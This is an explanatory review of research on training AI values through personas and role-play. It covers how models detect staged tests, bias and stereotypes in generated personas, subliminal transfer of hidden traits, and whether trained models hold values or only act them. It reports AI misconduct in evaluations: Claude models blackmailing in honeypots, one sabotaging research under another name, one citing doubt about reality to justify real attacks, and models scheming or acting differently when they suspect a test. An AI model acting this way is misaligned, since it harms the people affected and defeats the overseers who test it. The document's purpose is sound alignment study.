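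### Did the staged scenarios cause it?

These experiments show that recognising a test changed the model's behaviour, but not where the habit came from. Anthropic said it lacked a complete picture but expected a link with its expanded safety training, which covered behaviour similar to that in some of the tests. Two observations fit this explanation. Similar remarks appeared during training, mostly in high-stakes scenarios where the model acted as an agent. A feature for fake or suspicious content also became more active on honeypot prompts as training went on, while features changed very little on ordinary text.

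Claude Opus 4.5 was trained without honeypots. An early version mentioned tests less often than Sonnet 4.5 had, but the rate rose during training and ended at a similar level. Anthropic now suspected that the cause was other training, which had encouraged the model to think about the motives behind a user's request. Suppressing the model's recognition that it was being tested affected Opus 4.5's behaviour less than Sonnet 4.5's, though the two experiments used somewhat different methods and tests. Removing the honeypots may therefore have made the recognition matter less, but it didn't stop the model from mentioning tests.

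Other kinds of training can have a similar effect. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment that needed no remarks from the model. The researchers first used synthetic documents to teach models to link tests with type hints, which are optional labels in Python code. They could then look for the labels in a model's code as a sign that it expected a test. Fine-tuning on flattering answers increased this sign, although that data contained no staged temptations. At OpenAI, training against scheming made two models scheme much less, but also increased their awareness of their situation, according to the talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?*

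A direct experiment would train two copies of a model, one with honeypots and one without but otherwise identically, and count how often each mentions a test. Kutasov and colleagues trained models that differed in roughly this way, but they report only how often the models misbehaved. Staged scenarios plausibly taught Sonnet 4.5 to recognise tests, but this is unproven, and they are unlikely to be the only cause.

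The problem persists. *Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi Mowshowitz's review of that model's May 2026 system card, notes that the model mentioned tests more often than other recent Claude models, although one measure showed the opposite. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model made such remarks too often for the tests to be reliable. Penalising the remarks would be risky, since a model might stop mentioning tests while still recognising them. With Opus 4.5, Anthropic only removed training material that it suspected of causing the problem.

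In 2025 Anthropic argued that if a real situation seems outlandish, it is safer for a model to doubt that it is real than to play along with something harmful. That is true if doubt makes the model hold back, but the Claude model that attacked real targets in 2026 used the same doubt as an excuse to continue.

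## What distortions do generated personas bring into the data?

A collection of personas can be badly skewed even when each persona is believable. If a model invents 1,000 American voters and 900 of them support the same party, no single description looks wrong. The skew appears only when someone compares the whole set with real voters. Generated personas can misrepresent what people think and what members of a social group are like. A teacher model can also pass on traits that readers can't detect in the text it generates.

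### How much of the persona did a model write?

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested whether simulated opinions change as a model writes more of each persona. They compared four kinds:

1. **Meta personas** give only basic facts such as age, sex, race and state, sampled from US census data. No language model is involved.
2. **Objective tabular personas** add facts such as income, education and occupation. A model fills these in, using the census's own categories.
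3. **Subjective tabular personas** also include political affiliation, leisure interests and similar details in the model's own words.
4. **Descriptive personas** are free portraits that a model writes from the census facts.

A persona's census facts have to come from data on how attributes occur together. Sampling each attribute separately can produce a persona who earns $500,000 a year and can't afford health insurance.

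The researchers sampled 1,000 people per state and had six open models expand them into about a million personas. A model then read each persona and voted on its behalf in the presidential elections of 2016, 2020 and 2024. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and voted, the meta personas came closest to the real results. The vote moved further left as the model wrote more of the persona, and with descriptive personas the Democrats won every state in 2024. The votes for 2016 and 2020 drifted in a similar way, even though the models had probably seen those results in training.

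To measure the error, Li and colleagues used

alignment = 1 − W(p̂, p)

where W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn the simulated result p̂ into the real one p. With two candidates, this is the difference between the vote shares. If a candidate won 45% of a state's vote and the simulation gives 70%, the alignment is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

The voting model could have caused the drift instead of the personas, so the researchers gave each model's personas to all the other models. The pattern persisted across models, but four of the six descend from Meta's Llama, so this check is less independent than it looks. Another model, Yi-34B, leaned clearly to the right, so the direction of the drift depends on the model.

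The drift also appeared outside elections. The more detail a model wrote into the personas, the more often they chose an expensive green car over a cheaper one, the humanities over science and engineering, and *La La Land* over *Transformers*. Li and colleagues had no survey data for these questions, so they couldn't say which answers were wrong. They suspect the personas' tone is partly responsible. Descriptive personas were the most cheerful, with many mentions of love, pride, family and community and few of hardship. Instructing the voting model to be neutral made little difference.

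More detail can make a simulation more accurate. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also started from census data and had a model add life experiences and interests. As the profiles became more detailed and realistic, personality varied with age in a way that more closely matched human surveys. A life story may help a model infer how sociable someone is but give it more chances to introduce its own political bias.

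### From simulated votes to preference pairs

Li and colleagues measured simulated opinions and didn't train a model on them. The same skew could enter training data whenever a persona chooses between two replies, as GPT-4o did for the synthetic users in *FSPO*. DPO might then amplify it. If a share q of the personas prefers reply A to reply B, the DPO loss for that pair is lowest when

β · [ change in log-probability of A − change in log-probability of B ] = log( q / (1 − q) )

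Suppose real people are evenly divided. Then q is 0.5, the right-hand side is 0, and training doesn't change the balance between the replies. If 70% of the personas choose A, the right-hand side is 0.85. With β at 0.1, the bracket has to reach 8.5, which makes A almost 4,800 times more likely relative to B than before. Training usually stops well short of this point, but a moderate error in the personas can still produce a large shift in the student.

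Distortions in the personas are most dangerous for a model trained on everyone's choices together, and less so for one that adapts to each user, as in *FSPO*. In data based on a constitution, the invented users' politics mainly affect which questions they ask, because the users don't decide which reply is better.

### Taking more of the persona from real data

Since the census-only personas did best, one remedy is to take as many attributes as possible from real data. In *A Large-Scale Simulation on Large Language Models for Decision-Making in Political Science*, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2024) used a statistical program to build more than 330,000 personas from census and commercial data. They then used GPT-4o to simulate how a sample of these personas in 21 states would vote in the 2020 election.

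| Information given to GPT-4o | Average error (percentage points) | Average lean |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 22.8 | 22.8 towards Democrats |
| The same, plus candidates and policies | 15.0 | 15.0 towards Democrats |
| The same, after first inferring the persona's ideology | 5.2 | 0.3 towards Republicans |

A large skew remained even when no language model had written the personas, because GPT-4o still had to guess how each person would vote. The direction of the skew also varied. Given the demographic facts of real respondents to a 2016 election survey, GPT-4o predicted that 63% would vote Republican, but 47.7% actually did.

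An accurate total can also hide errors about groups. Yu and colleagues found that the models exaggerated voting differences by gender, race and education. Suppose 55% of women and 45% of men vote for a party, with equal numbers of each. A simulation that gives 75% and 25% has the same total of 50%, but makes the gap between women and men five times as large.

### Stereotypes

In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) define stereotypes as traits that people broadly associate with a group in ways that reinforce existing social hierarchies. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for 2,700 self-descriptions covering five ethnic groups and three genders, with prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself."

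They then looked for words that distinguish a group from white people and from men, whom English texts tend to treat as the default. Each word receives a score

z = (log-odds in the group's texts − log-odds in the default texts) / standard error

and counts as distinctive above 1.96. Suppose "resilience" appears 30 times in 10,000 words about one group and 3 times in 10,000 words about the default. The log-odds differ by about 2.3, and the standard error is roughly √(1/30 + 1/3), or 0.61, so z is about 3.8. The full method also adjusts for how common the word is in the other texts.

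In the generated personas, the distinctive words for Asian women included "petite" and "delicate", and those for Middle Eastern people included "religious" and "headscarf". Nonbinary personas talked about gender, identity and norms. "Resilience" appeared mostly in descriptions of Black women and other women of colour. None of the top words was negative, so a filter for insulting language would have let all of them through.

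Earlier researchers had given some of the same prompts to white and Black Americans. The models' descriptions contained more words from published lists of stereotypes than those written by people. But the lists are a crude measure. GPT-3.5 described white people as tall and athletic so often that its white personas contained more words from the list of Black stereotypes than its Black personas did.

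### Caricature

A persona becomes a caricature when its identity crowds out whatever it is supposed to be talking about. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, require two things. A classifier must be able to tell the persona's texts from those of an unspecified "person" on the same topic, which they call individuation. The texts must also exaggerate what is typical of the persona:

exaggeration = [ c(persona, topic) − c(topic) ] / [ c(persona) − c(topic) ]

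Each c is the average cosine similarity between a set of texts and an axis that runs from the topic's typical words to the persona's. The value c(topic) comes from texts with no particular persona, and c(persona) from texts with no particular topic. If c(topic) is 0.1, c(persona) is 0.5 and c(persona, topic) is 0.3, exaggeration is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. A score of 0 means the persona discusses the topic as anyone would, and a score of 1 means its texts lean as far towards the persona's typical words as texts with no particular topic do.

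When GPT-4 wrote forum comments about computers and electronics as a nonbinary person, it wrote mostly about identity. Nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas had the highest exaggeration scores. General topics, such as health, produced more caricature than specific ones, so Cheng and colleagues recommend being specific. For example, a dilemma about two missing doses of morphine gives a persona more to discuss than a request for thoughts on honesty at work. However, detailed prompts also tend to make answers more alike.

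A low score doesn't rule out stereotypes. The "woman" persona scored low, although without a topic GPT-4 had her praise a new vacuum cleaner.

### People who don't fit the pattern

Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, studied personas with an unexpected combination of traits, such as a political liberal who wants more military spending. Models were 9.7% less steerable towards these personas than towards more typical ones, and sometimes wrote the stereotypical opinion instead of the persona's own. Models trained on human feedback followed personas better but expressed a narrower range of views.

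This matters for examples about values because unusual combinations of traits are often the hardest cases. A developer might ask for a devout nurse who supports assisted dying and get one who opposes it.

Generated personas can also understate the variety within a group. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024) tested four models in studies that had 3,200 participants and covered 16 demographic identities. The models misrepresented groups and portrayed their members as too similar. Training on such personas would add to the loss of diversity that fine-tuning on survey answers already causes.

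Personality scores can bring in stereotypes even when the prompt names no group. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) had five models invent people from answers to a personality questionnaire. All five tended to invent young, educated, white, heterosexual Westerners with centrist or progressive views. But at the maximum score for psychoticism, a trait that includes hostility and disregard for convention, several models produced too many nonbinary and LGBTQ+ people. A developer who used such scores to create hostile users could accidentally link hostility with sexual and gender minorities.

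### Stereotypes in more recent models

Newer models do very well on tests that ask them to recognise bias, but this hasn't stopped them from writing stereotypes. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), in *StereoTales*, collected about 650,000 short stories in ten languages from 23 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each prompt fixed one attribute of the main character, such as religion or income, and the model filled in the rest. The researchers then looked for pairs of attributes that occurred together too often:

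lift(a, b) = P(b | a) / P(b)

If 10% of all characters work in finance but 30% of Jewish characters do, the pair "Jewish" and "works in finance" has a lift of 3. The study kept pairs with a lift of at least 2 that passed a significance test, and asked 247 people in the UK whether each pair reinforced a harmful stereotype.

Each of the 23 models produced between 20 and 45 pairs that the raters considered harmful. Twelve linked Jewish characters with finance, and all 23 linked nonbinary characters with the arts. Larger and more capable models did no better.

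Several models can share the writing, as they did for PLURAL. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *PersonaHate* that training data for hate-speech detectors covered a wider range when eight models wrote it instead of one. But mixing models removes only the faults they don't share. In *StereoTales*, a quarter of the harmful pairs appeared in the output of at least half the models.

The wording of the prompt helped somewhat. Forbidding stereotypes reduced the number of harmful pairs, while asking for diverse and inclusive characters didn't.

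People still need to check the results, since LLM judges have their own biases. The judges' ratings broadly agreed with the human ones (correlation 0.62), but the judges underestimated harm related to age, religion, immigration, education and income. Human raters can miss harm too. All the raters in this study lived in the UK, and roughly half the harmful pairs that a model produced appeared in only one or two languages, so a British rater may not recognise a stereotype that matters to readers of Hindi.

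In ordinary fine-tuning, a stereotyped user persona does limited damage unless the assistant's answer accepts the stereotype. But a student model trained on whole simulated scenes, as in MATRIX, learns to write the stereotyped characters too.

### Personas from real posts

Another remedy is to base each persona on a real person's writing. *SYNTHIA* (Rahimzadeh, Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues, 2025) took public posts from the social network Bluesky, removed names and contact details, and used Gemma 3 27B to turn each user's posts into a first-person life story. It covered about 3,000 users, each with 100 to 1,000 posts over two years.

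They compared these personas with Anthology, an earlier collection of life stories that a model invented freely, and with the human-written personas of Persona-Chat. They matched each collection to the demographics of the people in two Pew surveys, then had a model answer the survey questions as each persona. The table shows the distance between the simulated and real answers, so lower numbers are better.

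| Personas | 2018 survey | 2021 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Synthia (Gemma 3 27B) | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Anthology method (Gemma 3 27B) | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Anthology (Llama 3 70B) | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Persona-Chat (people) | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Real respondents compared with one another | 0.06 | 0.08 |

When the same model wrote life stories with and without real posts, the posts helped a great deal on one survey and not at all on the other. Averaged over nine combinations of models for the survey simulation, Synthia tied with the original Anthology on the first survey and beat it on the second, 0.38 to 0.43 (lower is better). All the personas remained much further from real people than real people were from one another. Persona-Chat's result also shows that human authors don't guarantee accuracy, since a few sentences about skiing and Mexican food reveal little about someone's opinions.

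Synthia's clearest gain over Anthology was in consistency. An LLM judge found a contradiction in 63% of the Anthology personas, 18% of Synthia's and 4% of Persona-Chat's. One Anthology character believed that *The Lion King* and *Mary Poppins* came out around the same time, though they came out 30 years apart. These rates are approximate, because the judge agreed with human annotators only 69% of the time. One of Synthia's supposed contradictions is a person from a wealthy family who wants to help immigrant parents with living expenses, which is odd but possible. Persona-Chat's personas are much shorter, which leaves less room for contradictions.

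The model still invents some details when it writes personas from real posts. The posts supported about 75% of the claims in a persona when a user had more than 200 posts, and 58% when a user had fewer than 20. Bluesky's users also don't represent any country's population, and matching their demographics can't fully correct for how the opinions of people who choose to join differ from those of people who don't. Rahimzadeh and colleagues didn't train a model on the personas, so the personas' effect on a student model's values is unknown.

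### Traits that the text doesn't show

Writing better personas and reading the data carefully can't catch a trait that leaves no visible sign in the text. Cloud, Le and colleagues showed in 2025 that a student model can pick up such a trait from text generated by a teacher model, which they called subliminal learning. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) describe the standard experiment in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. The teacher is given a system prompt saying that it loves cats, and then continues lists of numbers. A student trained on those numbers, without the system prompt, becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found that misaligned behaviour could spread in the same way.

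They also found that the effect depended on the teacher and student having the same starting model. A simplified calculation explains why. Suppose the two share the starting weights θ₀, and fine-tuning has since changed the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how each output responds to each weight. A student at θ₀ that learns to copy those outputs, with squared error as its loss, takes a first step of ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The part of this step in the teacher's direction is proportional to

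Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η |JΔ|²

which can't be negative. Copying the teacher on any input, including lists of numbers, therefore never moves the student away from the teacher's direction on that first step, and usually moves it closer. A student with different starting weights has a different J, and the guarantee disappears.

Transfer is weaker but still possible without the guarantee. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many small models on number lists from teachers with a favourite animal and compared them with controls whose teachers had none. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students had a stronger preference for the animal than any control, and the median gain among those students was 35 percentage points. When the two differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data, only 19% of students exceeded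 every control, and their median gain was less than one point.

Starting from the same model as the teacher mattered much less when students copied the teacher's probabilities for each token instead of its finished text, and same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. Dhoot and colleagues trained their cautious characters this way, so choosing a teacher from another model family may offer little protection in their case.

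### When the teacher is in character

A teacher model usually plays a role through a persona in its prompt, with its weights unchanged. Hu and colleagues point out that subliminal learning from such a teacher is a special case of context distillation. On average, the teacher's own system prompt predicts its answers at least as well as any other, even if the answers are only numbers. A student trained on those answers without the prompt can therefore match them better by behaving as though it had the prompt.

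Hidden transfer of a character's traits helps when the developer wants those traits, as in the introspection stage of Maiya and colleagues' character training, but it is a problem when the character is bad. For example, if a model plays a ruthless hospital manager and a developer keeps only the manager's harmless emails about meeting times, training the same model on those emails could still make it somewhat more ruthless. Hidden transfer may also help explain why filtering did so little in Dixit's experiment, though the actions left after filtering could have given visible clues.

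The effect may also spread beyond the role. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that student models often gain both the teacher's trait and related traits.

A judge playing a character can pass on a preference without writing anything. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral Qwen 2.5 7B write five lists of numbers for each prompt. A second copy, instructed to love a certain animal, scored each list by how much that instruction raised the list's probability. The best and worst lists became a preference pair. Training a student model on these pairs increased its preference for the animal, and swapping the labels reduced it, though the effect was weak for pandas. Choosing a best and a worst from five lists gives only 20 possible results, or about 4.3 bits per prompt. The main experiments relied on the judge's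 internal probabilities, so they don't show that a judge who only states a verdict, such as the retired teacher in Osaka, would have the same effect.

Most of this evidence concerns small models and favourite animals. Values are usually explicit in role-play data about them, and the student model probably learns far more from these explicit statements than from hidden signals.

### Finding and removing hidden traits

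Hidden transfer through written answers is weaker when the teacher comes from a different model family than the student, but the student can lose more of its general ability, as in de la Fuente and Conmy's experiment. Transfer between families also becomes more likely when the questions cover many subjects, as they do in most data on values.

Hu and colleagues' method, SALVE, can be used to inspect data before training. It searches for the system prompt that best predicts a dataset and has the model put that prompt into words. It recovered a prompt naming the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts on number lists written under four animal prompts. It also worked on real preference data that the researchers had selected to encourage sycophancy or misalignment. SALVE sometimes found the animal even when ordinary training hadn't passed the preference on, so finding a trait in the data doesn't necessarily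 mean a student model will learn it.

Removing the signal is harder because a developer has to know which trait to look for. In *The Balloon Effect* (2026), most of the hidden transfer came from the 12% of tokens at which two teachers with different favourite animals made different predictions. Leaving those tokens out of training reduced the transfer to 14% of its original size, but a developer needs a second teacher with a contrasting trait to find them.

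To check whether a persona has given a student model unwanted traits, a developer can train a second student on answers the same teacher wrote without the persona, then compare the two students on a wide range of behaviour. The comparison could reveal a trait that nobody had noticed in the data, though it wouldn't identify the text responsible.

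## Does the trained model hold the values or only act the part?

Role-play data consists of lines written for a part, so a student model trained on it may learn to produce such lines without holding the values they express. For example, a model trained on thousands of replies by a frank and kind adviser might tell every nurse to report missing morphine, but if it managed a hospital's drug records, it might still alter the entries to hide missing doses.

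Experiments can show whether a value still guides the model when a user tells it to drop the act, when the setting is unfamiliar, when following the value has a downside, or when later training rewards the opposite. None of these tests can establish whether the model has convictions in the way a person does.

### What does training change?

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), an influential paper, treats the assistant itself as a role. It compares a chatbot to a performer in improvised theatre, who doesn't commit to one character in advance. Many characters fit the start of a conversation, and each new line makes some less likely.

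Pressure then works by changing which character fits best. For an honest AI and a ruthless one, the odds after the model has read a prompt are

odds after = odds before × P(prompt | honest) / P(prompt | ruthless)

Suppose, in an invented example, that training has made the honest character 99 times as likely as the ruthless one. Suppose also that a prompt with an urgent mission, a hostile manager and compromising emails is 300 times as common in stories about ruthless AIs as in stories about honest ones. The odds of the honest character then fall to 99/300, or 0.33, so the model has about a 25% chance of playing it. A developer can raise the 99 by strengthening the assistant's character, or lower the 300 by adding stories in which honest AIs face such situations.

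Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, think that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training selects one of them, the Assistant, and refines its traits. They predict what a training example teaches by asking what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt. Praise for bullying teaches a child to bully, unless the child was playing a bully in a school play, in which case it teaches the child to act. Similarly, training on insecure code can make a model express a wish to harm people, but not if the training prompts ask for insecure code.

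On this view, deleting the role-play prompt before training makes a principled answer evidence about the assistant itself. If the prompt remains, the answer is evidence only that the assistant follows instructions to play a part. For the same reason, a developer who trains on a ruthless character's lines would want to keep the prompt.

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant character explains everything the model does. The underlying model might have aims of its own and use the character as a mask, or it might be like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims. If the character is a mask, the model would behave well only while that served its own aims, however good the character was. Ordinary tests of behaviour can't easily distinguish these possibilities.

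A third view is that values taught late in training change the model only superficially. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes evidence that models resist later training and revert to tendencies from pretraining, an effect called alignment elasticity. It adds that pretraining usually accounts for most of the data and computation. If this view is right, the model should first fail to act on those values in settings that the late training didn't cover, and further training should weaken them even when it has nothing to do with ethics.

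These views overlap. Kutasov and colleagues combine two of them, attributing Claude's blackmail to a gap in its safety training and a return to acting like the AI characters in fiction.

### Telling the model to stop acting

Maiya and colleagues reasoned that an actor behaves differently offstage, so a trait that goes deeper than role-play should persist when the model is told to stop performing. They gave their character-trained models 500 requests and repeated them with eight added instructions. One instruction was to ignore any notion of role-play and respond in a way true to the model's real identity. They then used a classifier to predict which of the 11 personas had produced each answer.

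The classifier's score, called F1, combines two shares:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For the poetic persona, P is the share of answers labelled poetic that came from the poetic model, and R is the share of the poetic model's answers that the classifier labelled poetic. If the classifier labels 50 answers as poetic, 45 of them correctly, and misses 15 other answers from the poetic model, then P is 0.9, R is 0.75 and F1 is about 0.82.

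Models given the persona only in a system prompt often fell back into the usual assistant voice. Activation steering held up well in Llama and Gemma but not in Qwen. The fine-tuned models had the highest average scores, and the full method beat distillation alone.

In a second test, the original model, before any character training, answered the first message. The user then wrote "Tell me more", and the trained model had to continue the conversation even though the first answer was not in its persona's voice. The table shows how well the classifier recognised the persona in the second answer.

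| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Distillation and self-written data | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The self-written data clearly made the personas more persistent. But the classifier detects writing style, and most of the 11 personas consist of little more than a style. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the sarcastic Llama joked about Arnold Schwarzenegger and the poetic one described rivers carving stone. Both declined to help, as the original Llama had. The classifier could tell these models apart even though they had made the same decision, and it could also detect a gentle voice in a reply that recommends something cruel.

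The first test also treats a return to the ordinary assistant's voice as the end of the performance, but training produced that voice too. An instruction to be genuine is part of the prompt like any other instruction, and a model can respond by playing a character who is being genuine.

### Repeating a belief and standing by it

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used characters with outdated beliefs to separate what a model says in character from what it believes. The characters were ten historical figures, including Darwin, and five general types of people from the past. For each character, they collected false statements the character would have accepted, such as that light travels through an invisible ether, and false statements the character would have rejected.

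They measured belief partly with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. It learned from 800 true and 800 false statements, and the researchers rescaled its output so that

score = (s − s_false) / (s_true − s_false)

Here s is the probe's raw output for a statement, and s_false and s_true are its averages for false and true statements. A typical falsehood scores 0 and a typical truth scores 1. If training raises the ether statement's score from 0.1 to 0.3, the model's internal activity has moved a fifth of the way from false to true.

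The researchers also tested behaviour. They presented a false claim as the model's own statement, challenged the model with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and recorded whether it stood by the claim. In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training | Shift towards "true" | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
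|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Training on bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After simple fine-tuning, the model identified itself as the character 98% of the time, but it usually abandoned the character's false beliefs at the first challenge, often while still speaking as the character. This is a strong reason not to treat a stable style as proof of stable values.

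Maiya and colleagues' method changed the model more deeply. The trained model defended only 13.5% of the falsehoods that the character would have rejected, so it wasn't simply defending falsehoods indiscriminately. It also denied modern truths much more often than the original model did. The model in the last row had become broadly misaligned without being given a historical character. It was tested on different false statements, including denials of atrocities, so its results are only roughly comparable with those in the other rows.

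Character training also involves several stages and more kinds of data than the simple fine-tuning. Both kinds of trained model still had the persona in their system prompts during the tests. The probe may respond to how plausible a statement sounds instead of whether the model treats it as true. The experiment shows that training can make a model do more than recite a role, but a value, such as a commitment to telling the pharmacist about missing morphine, might behave differently from a belief about ether.

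### Claude under another name

If values belong to a character, the model may not act on them when it plays someone else. This could be why Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the scenario wasn't called Claude. Kutasov and colleagues chose the other names at random, and a name gives no reason to sabotage research or refrain from it, so the safety training had apparently tied good conduct partly to the character called Claude.

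Misbehaviour was still fairly common with the name, and the comparison covers only one scenario. But the result fits both the role-play account and the persona selection model, and it matters in practice because businesses often choose their own name for an assistant.

Models trained on documents about Claude's constitution also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't fully identify with the Claude persona. The gap remained when they added examples of an assistant giving answers in line with the constitution, and they also found it in Claude Opus 4.5. Similarly, a person who had studied a religion without joining it could describe its teachings but state different beliefs of their own.

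Neither answer necessarily shows how the model will behave. The experimental models that remembered more of the constitution also gave better open-ended answers and blackmailed less often. Kutasov and colleagues see this as evidence that the models had partly internalised the document. However, the models had also trained on different amounts of text, which could have improved each score independently. During later reinforcement learning, recall of the constitution improved but open-ended answers didn't, and the researchers can't fully explain this.

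### What a story can show

To change which characters a model falls back on, Kutasov and colleagues trained it on fiction. They gave the constitution to a pretrained model, which wrote stories about superintelligent AIs that live by it. Training on 14 million tokens of these stories before ordinary fine-tuning substantially reduced misbehaviour in the honeypots, even though the stories weren't about blackmail or similar temptations.

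A story can show why an AI acted, even if the AI never tells anyone its motive. In a chat, the assistant can say that it left the drug records alone because patients matter, but it says this to someone who may be judging it, and an assistant that only feared getting caught could say the same thing. A narrator can describe the AI noticing that nobody checks the records, being tempted by a clean report, and thinking of the patient who spent the night in pain.

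Stories also let a developer show this decision-making without writing it directly into the model's private reasoning. In a later set of about 12,000 stories, Kutasov and colleagues narrated the AI's inner life in detail. The characters set boundaries, handled self-criticism and stayed calm in difficult conversations, many of them with ordinary users. Adding these stories to the other documents reduced blackmail and other honeypot misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

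Training on a large collection of constitutional documents, with an emphasis on good stories, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Rewriting the documents as questions and answers taught the constitution less well. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that models mostly gain knowledge from documents, while a chat answer containing unfamiliar facts may teach the model that the assistant makes things up.

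The fall to 19% can't come from copying the tested scenes, so it is better evidence that the model holds the values than success after training on honeypots would be. The model still blackmails in almost one run in five. The researchers also don't know which quality of the stories matters, and any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well as those about psychological health. Because the student model learns from narrated motives only as text, it could learn to describe noble motives more reliably than it acts on them.

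### The same examples, different motives

The same good behaviour can come from different motives, so *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tries to instil the intended motive before fine-tuning. In midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, the model learns from synthetic documents about its specification, which serves the same purpose as a constitution. It then learns from examples of behaviour. Identical examples can lead to different behaviour in new situations, depending on the documents used in midtraining. According to Khursheed and colleagues, the work also found that documents explaining the values behind rules made models less likely to reinterpret those rules as an excuse for breaking them.

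Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, examined how firmly such documents fix a motive. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described AIs that follow a charter, which gives priority to the suitable crew with the fewest voyages that year and never mentions cost. Another set described AIs that hire the cheapest crew. They trained each model on one of the two sets, then on the same 8,192 examples, in which both motives led to the same choice.

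The researchers then tested the models on voyages where the motives conflicted. The model given documents about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the model given documents about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The examples were identical for both models, so the difference came from the documents.

The motive was easy to change. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the assistant put cost first, the charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and less often as the fairer choice grew more expensive. With 2% charter examples in its training data, the profit model's preference for the cheapest crew fell from 92% to 46%.

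The 8,028 ambiguous examples fit both motives equally well, so they gave no evidence about which one was at work. All the fine-tuning evidence about the motive came from the other 164 examples, which makes the effect of that 2% less surprising. Still, 190 million tokens of documents had not made the charter strong enough to withstand those 164 examples.

The change hardly showed in ordinary conversation. The altered model demonstrated knowledge of the charter, recited it and stated a preference for rules over profit about as often as before, so asking it about its values would have given almost no warning of how it assigned crews.

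Reinforcement learning weakened the link between documents and choices in another way. After supervised training on an ambiguous task, a Gemma model trained on documents about the charter was 34 percentage points more likely to follow it than a control. After reinforcement learning on the same task, without written reasoning, the gap was only 8 points. When the model reasoned in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheaper crew. Baines and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

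The documents also had a limited effect on rules that the examples never showed. The fine-tuning examples covered five of the charter's seven clauses. On the other two, training on the documents raised one model's compliance from 19% to 53% and another's from 26% to 37%. These experiments mostly used one training run per condition and a simple invented task. Companies may also have better, unpublished methods.

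### Values from the start of pretraining

If late training leaves only a thin layer, values should go deeper when they come earlier. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, tested this by adding a character's thoughts to the pretraining text itself:

1. They took 500 billion tokens of pretraining text and had a classifier find the harmful documents. They selected all of these and an equal amount of harmless text, about 10% of all documents.
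2. A Qwen model read each selected document up to a random point, together with a constitution. It then wrote a short first-person reflection on what it had read, about 53 tokens long, and often cited an article of the constitution.
3. They inserted the reflection at that point, after a marker that showed a change of speaker, and trained a model with 3 billion parameters on the result.
4. They fine-tuned the model on 300,000 conversations in which the assistant answered in the same character. They call this step persona binding, because it connects the character from pretraining to the assistant that users meet.

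A second model received the same reflections only in the last part of pretraining. Both models learned from the same tokens and had the same fine-tuning, so comparing them is a fair test of timing. The early model followed the constitution better. In moral dilemmas that neither had trained on, it chose the risky option about 19 percentage points less often. It ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, whereas the late model and a model trained without reflections both ranked learning and creativity highest.

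With a smaller model and 100 billion tokens, the advantage on the dilemmas was only about 4 points, so it may grow with scale. Early reflections gave no such advantage against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), where the late model did as well or better.

The first-person voice of the reflections mattered, since the smaller model followed the constitution hardly better with third-person reflections than with none. Much of the early model's advantage in the dilemmas depended on binding, and disappeared when Minder and colleagues fine-tuned on ordinary assistant answers instead of answers in character. They also removed every fine-tuning conversation that cited certain articles of the constitution, so that these articles appeared only in the pretraining data. The early model still cited them at 21% of its usual rate, while a model without reflections never did.

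To test how robust the result was, the researchers then removed the internal pattern that drives refusals. This made all the models easy to jailbreak, but the early models still did better at following the constitution and on the dilemmas. Further training on chemistry lessons weakened every model's values, though the early models stayed ahead. Mixing 3,000 of the old safety examples into the 60,000 lessons largely restored those values.

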